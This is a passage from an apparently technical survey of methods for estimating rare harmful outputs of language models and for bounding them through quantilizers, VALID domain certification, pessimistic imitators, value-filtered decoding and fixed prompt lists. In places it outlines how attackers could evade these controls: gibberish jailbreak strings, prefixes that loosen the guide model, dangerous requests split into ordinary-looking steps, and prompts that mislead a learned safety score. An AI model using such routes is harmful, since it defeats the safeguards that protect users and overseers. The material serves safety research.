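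The factors vary more in long runs because the ratios at each turn multiply. Suppose that among harmful runs of 50 turns, the logarithm of the ratio at each turn varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the harm rate is one in 100,000 and the unsafe model raises it to 10%, importance sampling would need about 27 times as many runs as direct sampling to reach the same precision. Steering only a few early turns would reduce the number of runs needed, but only for harms that begin in those turns.

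Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), estimate rare failure rates without using weights. They pair Qwen 3 4B with a version that has had its refusal direction removed, and blend the scores that the two models give to each next token. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 (the unsafe version) to 1 (the original). They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.7, 1% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9, the predicted rate for the original model is 0.01%.

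The 30-fold saving in their title refers to a ranking task. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to separate those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never would. A method can rank requests well and still get the rates wrong. Their method did beat importance sampling, but the version they tested sampled from the unsafe model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use. They observed the straight line in one pair of models and acknowledge that it may not hold elsewhere.

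Reichherzer and colleagues combine the two approaches. They take a model before and after safety fine-tuning, and create less safe versions by reversing the fine-tuning change and pushing past the original model. They choose how far to push using the KL divergence, which doesn't require labeling outputs. They then label one batch of outputs at that setting. The failures in this batch give both the failure rate at that setting and the slope of the line, because the slope of the log failure rate equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the sampled failures rise with the push.

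In 41 tests, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method worked down to rates of about one in 100,000, which is the rate the developer in the example needs to estimate. To allow for a threefold error, the developer would need an estimate of at most one in 300,000, and about one test in ten had a larger error than that.

The main test asked for one line of code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, so the failures were simple. On these short answers, importance sampling was more accurate than the fitted line. Longer functions can fail in several ways, which the less safe versions don't always reproduce. On those, importance sampling was sometimes far off and the fitted line did better. An agent's harmful plans probably resemble the longer functions.

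### Forecasting across many prompts

A developer who can't test every context might still be able to estimate how harmful the base distribution will be in the worst of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p of a bad output for each prompt in a small test set and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that, for the riskiest prompts, −log(−log p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

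For example, suppose one context in 100 has a base harm rate p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least one in 10,000. The value of −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of contexts multiplies it by two thirds. The worst of 1,000 contexts should have a base harm rate of about 0.01%, but the worst of 100,000 should have a rate of about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. With q = 0.1, the upper bounds on the quantilizer's harm rate in those last two cases are 17% and 65%.

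Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that a model had written to extract instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They forecast the worst of up to 90,000 prompts from as few as 100. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues later made a similar forecast with their own estimates of the full harm rate, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%.

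This line of work began with even simpler behaviour. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), had small models always write their most likely next token and estimated how often a random prompt would produce one particular token. Importance sampling over prompts worked best. They also tried treating parts of the model's activations as independent and recombining them, which turns 1,000 real prompts into a million synthetic cases. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the parts aren't independent and the method tends to overestimate rare events.

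*Estimating tail risk in neural networks*, a 2024 post from the Alignment Research Center, argues for methods that estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. Such methods are still worth trying because every other method here requires observing harm, in either the original model or a less safe one.

Most of these methods need the model's probabilities or activations, so outsiders can't use them on commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only prompts and replies. It turns lists of random numbers into prompts, keeps the prompts with the most severe replies, varies them slightly and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, five rounds reach the worst 1 in 100,000 prompts. They tested the method on ten open-weight models and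 two commercial ones, but only for replies that run on too long or repeat themselves. They warn that, because their mix of prompts is artificial, the results don't show how often these failures happen in real use.

| Method | What varies | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs for one prompt | Any prompt already in hand |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Outputs for one prompt | Any prompt already in hand; tested on harmful requests |
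| Reichherzer and colleagues | Outputs for one prompt or a fixed mix | Not the focus; tested on coding |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts from one source | Only attackers who don't adapt |
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts from a specified mix | None beyond that mix |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts from an artificial mix | None beyond that mix |
| Williams and colleagues | Contexts from past conversations | Only as often as they occur in ordinary traffic |

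None of these methods estimates how harmful the model would be after the worst prompt a determined attacker could write. Estimates for single prompts are still useful to people who look for attacks, because they can show progress that a few samples would miss, such as a rewording that raises the rate from one in a million to one in 1,000.

### Likelihood as a warning sign

Because estimates come from other contexts, it would help to know when a new context is unlike them. A cheap check is to compute how probable the text is under a reference model R, such as one trained on ordinary human writing. For a context x of T tokens, the average surprise is

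S(x) = −(1/T) · log R(x)

A developer can record the normal range of S on ordinary contexts and raise an alarm when S for a new context falls outside it. This flags the near-gibberish strings that some jailbreaks use, which have high S, and text that repeats in a loop, which has very low S. A high value also suggests that the context is unfamiliar, so earlier measurements may not apply to it. Harmless but unusual text, such as code in a rare programming language, will cause false alarms.

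Fluent harmful text passes the check because R measures how predictable the writing is, and a fraudster's letter can be as predictable as a bank's. The mixture of latent authors gives a limit on how much such text can stand out. If author a has weight w(a) in the reference model, then R(x) is at least w(a) · P_a(x), and therefore

−log R(x) ≤ −log P_a(x) + log( 1/w(a) )

The rarity of an author with weight w(a) adds at most log(1/w(a)) to the total surprise, however long the text is. For a weight of one in 500 million, this is 20 nats, or 0.02 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, while a single unexpected name can add 10 nats. As the text gets longer, the model assigns more probability to this author, and the average surprise due to the author's rarity, which might have revealed the change, approaches zero.

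The check is just as weak against slow shifts caused by the model's own output. If the reference is the same model, it was fairly likely to write every passage the model wrote, and selecting the best of ten such passages doesn't make the chosen one look odd. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, for instance, would have looked odd mainly at the start.

A more informative check compares two reference models, one trained on careful writers and one on the kind of text the developer fears. The difference between the log-likelihoods they assign to the context directly measures how the context has shifted the odds between the two sources. A system can also use ratios like this to enforce a limit as well as raise an alarm. But the developer needs examples of the feared text to train on, and the comparison will miss a harmful author who writes like neither model.

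*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to find other warning signs. It collects many examples of a rare kind of output and looks for features that take little compute to measure and appear early enough to monitor while the model is still writing. It demonstrates the method on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with unusually difficult prose as the rare event. A developer could collect harmful outputs from a steered model and test whether any feature of the context predicts them, at least for the kinds of harm that steering brings out.

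## Bounds that hold for every context

A quantilizer's theorem compares it with the model's own distribution in the same context, so a prompt that makes the model worse also makes the bound weaker. A designer can avoid this by comparing the system with something the prompt can't move. Let R be a fixed distribution over outputs that never reads the context, and suppose a system M satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ λ · R(y), for every context x and every output y

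Multiplying by the cost and summing, as before, gives

Σ M(y | x) c(y) ≤ λ · Σ R(y) c(y), for every context x

The right-hand side does not depend on the context x, so neither a jailbreak nor a long transcript of the model's own answers can change it. The cost must also depend only on the output, so if a command that deletes a folder is sabotage in some contexts, the designer has to count it as sabotage in all of them.

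A fixed reference also limits how useful the system can be. Suppose the correct replies to a question have a total probability of one in a billion under R, because R doesn't depend on the question. With λ = 10, the system can answer correctly at most once in 100 million tries. To answer reliably, it needs a λ near a billion, and the bound then rules out nothing unless harmful replies have a total probability below one in a billion under R. The problem is much milder when few answers are possible. If every answer is yes or no and R gives each a probability of one half, λ = 2 permits any reply to any question.

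### A guide that never sees the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, apply this idea to assistants with a narrow job. Their example is a health service's chatbot that a user tries to turn into an adviser on tax fraud. Their method, VALID, uses a capable model P and a much smaller guide model G, which they train only on permitted material. It works as follows:

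1. The capable model reads the prompt x and draws an answer y.
2. The guide reads the answer without the prompt and computes its probability, G(y).
3. VALID accepts the answer if log₂( P(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ k · N, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise it draws again. After T failed attempts, it returns the word "Abstained".

The resulting system M satisfies

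M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y), for every prompt x

To prove this, take any answer y. If y fails the test in step 3, VALID never returns it and the bound holds trivially. If y passes, rearranging the test gives P(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). VALID makes at most T attempts, and each returns y with probability at most P(y | x), the chance of drawing it.

To get a forbidden answer past VALID's test, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the answer fairly unlikely under P. Emde and colleagues compare the prompt "What does a cow drink?" with an instruction to repeat the sentence "The cow drinks milk". The instruction makes that answer much more likely under P but leaves G(y) the same, so the ratio of P to G rises and VALID becomes more likely to reject the answer.

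The threshold grows with N because likelihood ratios multiply across tokens. In an artificial example, the capable model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of a permitted answer and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio per token is therefore 2 for the permitted answer and 10 for the off-topic one.

| Tokens in the answer | Ratio for a permitted answer | Ratio for an off-topic answer |
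|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

A fixed cutoff of 500 would accept the two-token off-topic answer and reject the ten-token permitted one. With k = 2, the cutoff is a ratio of 4 per token, which separates off-topic answers from permitted ones at every length. For T = 1, the bound on the ten-token off-topic answer is (4 × 0.01)^10, or about 10^-14. The bound on the permitted answer is (4 × 0.05)^10, or about 10^-7. This is far above the answer's probability under the capable model, 10^-10, so the bound doesn't restrict that answer.

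The bound's tightness also depends on the answer's length. Each extra token multiplies the bound by 2^k times the geometric mean of the guide's per-token probabilities. With k = 2, the bound shrinks as the answer gets longer if that mean is below 1/4. If the mean is above 1/4, the bound exceeds 1 at every length and is vacuous.

### Certificates and refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains. They trained every guide from scratch.

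| Permitted domain | Capable model | Guide's parameters | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 33.7 million | Film reviews, an old Bible and other collections |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109.3 million | Other news categories, plus the collections above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | General questions, without the medical categories |

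They first set k in each domain so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of permitted answers. In all three domains, at least 95% of the off-topic texts then had a bound below 10^-10, which holds for any prompt. In the medical domain, the bound for 99% of the off-topic answers was at least two million times smaller than the probability the capable model gave them after an ordinary question. The median gap there was a factor of about 10^24, and it was larger in the other two domains.

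In practice a developer would more likely choose the bound first and accept the resulting refusal rate. For the medical assistant, Emde and colleagues required every answer in the off-topic test set to have a bound of at most 10^-5. VALID then wrongly rejected 15% of permitted answers when it had one attempt at each question. On a benchmark of medical questions, the capable model scored 73.4% without VALID. If only the correct answers that VALID would accept are counted, the score falls to 66.7% with a bound of 10^-5 and 47.7% with a bound of 10^-10.

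Allowing five attempts cut the wrongful rejection rate by about half for thresholds above k = 2 and increased the bound only by a factor of five. The guide doesn't have to be good at the task. On a toy task of sorting and changing strings, a model with the guide's architecture and training data produced valid sequences about 60% of the time, compared with about 91% for the larger model. But a guide can be too small. In the medical domain, a guide with 27 million parameters often gave bounds about 10 orders of magnitude looser than one with 60 million.

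### Single answers and sets of answers

VALID's certificates limit the probability of each forbidden answer separately, whereas a quantilizer's theorem limits expected cost over all outputs. Emde and colleagues suggest that a developer who handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year should aim for a bound of about 10^-9. That is roughly right for one exact string. But if the same advice on tax fraud can be phrased in a million ways, each with a bound of 10^-9, the bound on producing any of them is one in 1,000, which allows about 860 such responses a day at that request rate.

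Adding the bounds for all forbidden answers of N tokens gives

2^(kN) · T · G(forbidden answers of N tokens)

where the last factor is the chance that the guide itself writes such an answer. The best separation between medical and off-topic answers came at k = 5.35, where VALID rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the permitted ones. For answers of 100 tokens, 2^(kN) is then about 10^161. The total is informative only if the guide writes forbidden answers of that length less than once in 10^161 samples. That could be true, since the guide's probability for off-topic text falls very quickly with length, but no amount of sampling could confirm it. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the sum, because the set of forbidden answers is enormous and hard to define. They use the worst case in a finite test set instead.

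The guide's probabilities don't depend on the prompt, which is also a weakness. "Once a year" is a sensible reply from a tax assistant to someone who asks how often a report is due, but terrible advice for someone who asks how often to shower. The guide gives it the same probability in both cases. Emde and colleagues suggest training the capable model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. They also warn that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical guide might give "take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" similar probabilities, so VALID can keep an assistant on its subject without ensuring that its advice is safe.

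A quantilizer can use VALID as its base distribution:

Q(y | x) ≤ M(y | x) / q ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) / q

With q = 0.1, an answer whose probability VALID limits to 10^-10 has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, whatever the prompt. This holds only if the abstentions stay in the base distribution. If the developer discards them and keeps drawing until an answer passes the guide's check, T has no limit and the bound no longer holds.

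VALID also limits the effects of self-generated context. If a medical assistant drifted into mystical talk after a long exchange with another copy of itself, the capable model would assign a fairly high probability to more mystical talk, but the guide would not, so VALID would tend to reject the next mystical message. VALID is much less effective against harm that builds up over several messages, because the guide scores each message without the others. For example, someone could ask for a dangerous procedure one ordinary-looking step at a time.

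The guide reads the earlier tokens within an answer, so an attacker could ask the capable model to begin with a string of symbols that makes the guide assign a higher probability to whatever follows. Emde and colleagues think this would be difficult, because the attacker can't see the guide's probabilities and the guide has never learned how to write the forbidden material. The bound still holds for the full answer, including the symbols, but a successful string would loosen it.

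### An imitator that asks for help

A broad assistant needs a reference that can respond to the situation. Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022. It reads the context, but provably never gives an action more probability than the human demonstrator would, whatever the context.

The imitator starts with many candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. It ranks them by weight and keeps a model only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it:

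ν_α(a | x) = min ν(a | x), over all models ν that remain plausible

Suppose models A, B and C have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α = 0.2. Model B stays, because 30% is more than a fifth of 90%. Model C goes, because 10% is less than a fifth of 100%. The other two predict what the demonstrator would do with a damaged file:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
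| Repair the file | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Copy it first | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Delete it | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 10% |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 90%, so the pessimistic imitator asks a human for help the other 10% of the time. It gives deletion zero probability because one plausible model does. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models instead and give deletion a probability of at least 1.5%, which an optimizer could exploit.

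The guarantee requires that μ, the true model of the demonstrator, be among the candidates and stay plausible. Its weight can fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. So if α is less than δ times that starting weight, μ remains on the list at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator's probability for any action is then no higher than the demonstrator's, since μ is one of the models in the minimum. For every policy π, this gives

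KL(π ‖ μ) ≤ KL(π ‖ ν_α)

An agent that stays close to the pessimistic imitator stays at least as close to the demonstrator. Staying close to an ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee this. An agent with a finite KL budget will also never take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

A quantilizer gets the matching density-ratio bound:

Q(a | x) ≤ ν_α(a | x) / q ≤ μ(a | x) / q

This bound still varies somewhat with the context because the demonstrator responds to it. A forged email that would persuade a careful employee to send money can also work on the system, and with q = 0.1 it can succeed up to ten times as often. But a string of gibberish that makes a language model comply with harmful requests would gain the attacker nothing if it doesn't affect the demonstrator. The theorem also assumes that the data came from the demonstrator, so the system must not treat its own earlier actions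 as evidence of what the demonstrator does.

The drawback is that the imitator has to stop and ask for help. If μ starts with a weight of one in a million and the designer wants δ = 1%, α must be below one in 100 million. Models with a tiny share of the total weight then remain on the list, and any one of them can block an action. An agent that never asks for help also uses up its KL budget. Where the imitator would ask 10% of the time, acting anyway adds at least log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, per step, so a budget of 10 nats runs out within 95 steps. The imitator asks more often in unfamiliar situations because the models' predictions differ more there.

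Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the requests become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time. This still allows many requests. If the probability at step t were t^(-0.4), the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would make about 6,600 requests in its first million steps. By then it would be making about one request every 250 steps.

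Nobody can yet run this method on a language model because the full version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it experimentally. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the list of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. If all the models trained on similar text and made the same mistake, none would veto it.

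### Filtering by predicted safety

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical method that filters out risky continuations as the model writes. Let V be the probability that an answer will end up safe if the model continues from the current point by plain sampling. The filter allows a token only if V is at least a threshold c after that token, and it leaves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens unchanged.

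In theory, this guarantees for every prompt that the finished answer is safe with probability at least c. After each allowed token, plain sampling would produce a safe answer with probability at least c. Filtering the later tokens can't lower that probability, because it removes continuations that are less safe than average. A quantilizer that selects among finished answers would then do harm with probability at most (1 − c)/q.

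The floor depends on the filter having the exact value of V and on at least one token passing at every point the model reaches. A hostile prompt can threaten both assumptions. Einbinder and colleagues' implementation draws up to 40 candidates for each token and, if none passes, uses the one with the highest score. If only 1% of the model's probability is on acceptable tokens, all 40 candidates fail about 67% of the time.

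With an exact score, the filter could also be fairly unobtrusive. If p is the chance that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely, the share of its safe answers that the filter would disturb is at most

[ c / (1 − c) ] · [ (1 − p) / p ]

For a prompt where the model does harm once in 100,000 times, a filter with c = 0.9999 would disturb at most about 10% of safe answers. It would also limit harm to once in 10,000 times in every context, including a jailbreak.

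No one has an exact score, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to estimate V from the model's internal activations. Using this estimate does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. They can still guarantee a limit on how often the filter disturbs safe answers, provided new cases resemble the safe answers they used for calibration. An attacker may be able to choose a context in which the estimate is badly wrong, since the activations depend on the context.

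In ordinary tests on three collections of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, 76% to 93.5%, and 86% to 92.5%. In one example, when a user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unfiltered model starts giving advice about heists, while the filtered one turns to appraising and collecting jewellery.

With the remaining harm rates of 6.5% to 7.5%, the upper bound on a 0.1-quantilizer's harm rate would still be 65% to 75%. Those rates are also uncertain, because the language model that judged harm agreed with the researchers on only 91.4% of a sample of 280 answers. With random noise added to the scores, at least 85% of answers stayed harmless in every case. That is encouraging for ordinary estimation errors, but an attacker would look for prompts that push the score in one direction.

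### Allowing only tested prompts

The plainest option is to let the system see only prompts that the developer has tested. If X is the list of allowed prompts, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most

(1/q) · max over x in X of Σ P(y | x) c(x, y)

This is the adversary's maximum from earlier, but taken over a list short enough to measure. The reference is the model's own distribution, and the user can choose only among the versions the developer has checked. It suits jobs such as working on a fixed set of research problems or writing the same kind of report every week from data the developer controls.

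Most of the effort goes into testing. Showing that one prompt has a harm rate of at most one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean samples. To have 95% confidence in the results for 100 prompts together, the developer would need about 760,000 clean samples per prompt, or 76 million in total. The developer also has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

Even a little flexibility adds many prompts. If each of 100 prompts has three blanks with five options each, the list grows to 12,500. If a blank accepts free text, or the model reads a web page or an email during the task, the list becomes practically endless and the attacker can insert text.

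The model's own output causes the same problem if it goes back into the context. Deleting old turns reduces the number of possible contexts, but one paragraph of free text is enough to make the next context new. The developer can instead let each step pass on only a choice from a short list. If each step passes on one of four categories and the next prompt includes all earlier choices, a three-step task with 100 starting prompts has 2,100 contexts, which is few enough to test.

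A developer who selects once among whole runs doesn't need to restrict the steps in this way, because the only context in the bound is the starting prompt. But the developer still has to keep outside text from entering during a run, since it could differ from anything in the tests.

| Method | Reference distribution | What a prompt can still change | What earlier output can still change | Main cost |
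|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | The guide's distribution over answers, without the prompt | Which answer appears, and whether it fits the question | How harm builds up across answers that each look permitted | Wrongful refusals; works only in narrow domains |
| Pessimistic imitator | The lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives | The demonstrator's own behaviour, and how often the system asks for help | The same, provided the system doesn't learn from its own actions | Frequent interruptions; no practical version yet |
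| Value-filtered decoding | The model's distribution in the context, without low-scoring tokens | Both the model's behaviour and the accuracy of the learned score | The same as a prompt | Training the score; up to 40 candidates per token |
| Fixed prompts | The model's distribution for each tested prompt | Only which tested prompt applies | Nothing, if it stays out of the context or the tests cover whole runs | Millions of test samples; no free text from users |
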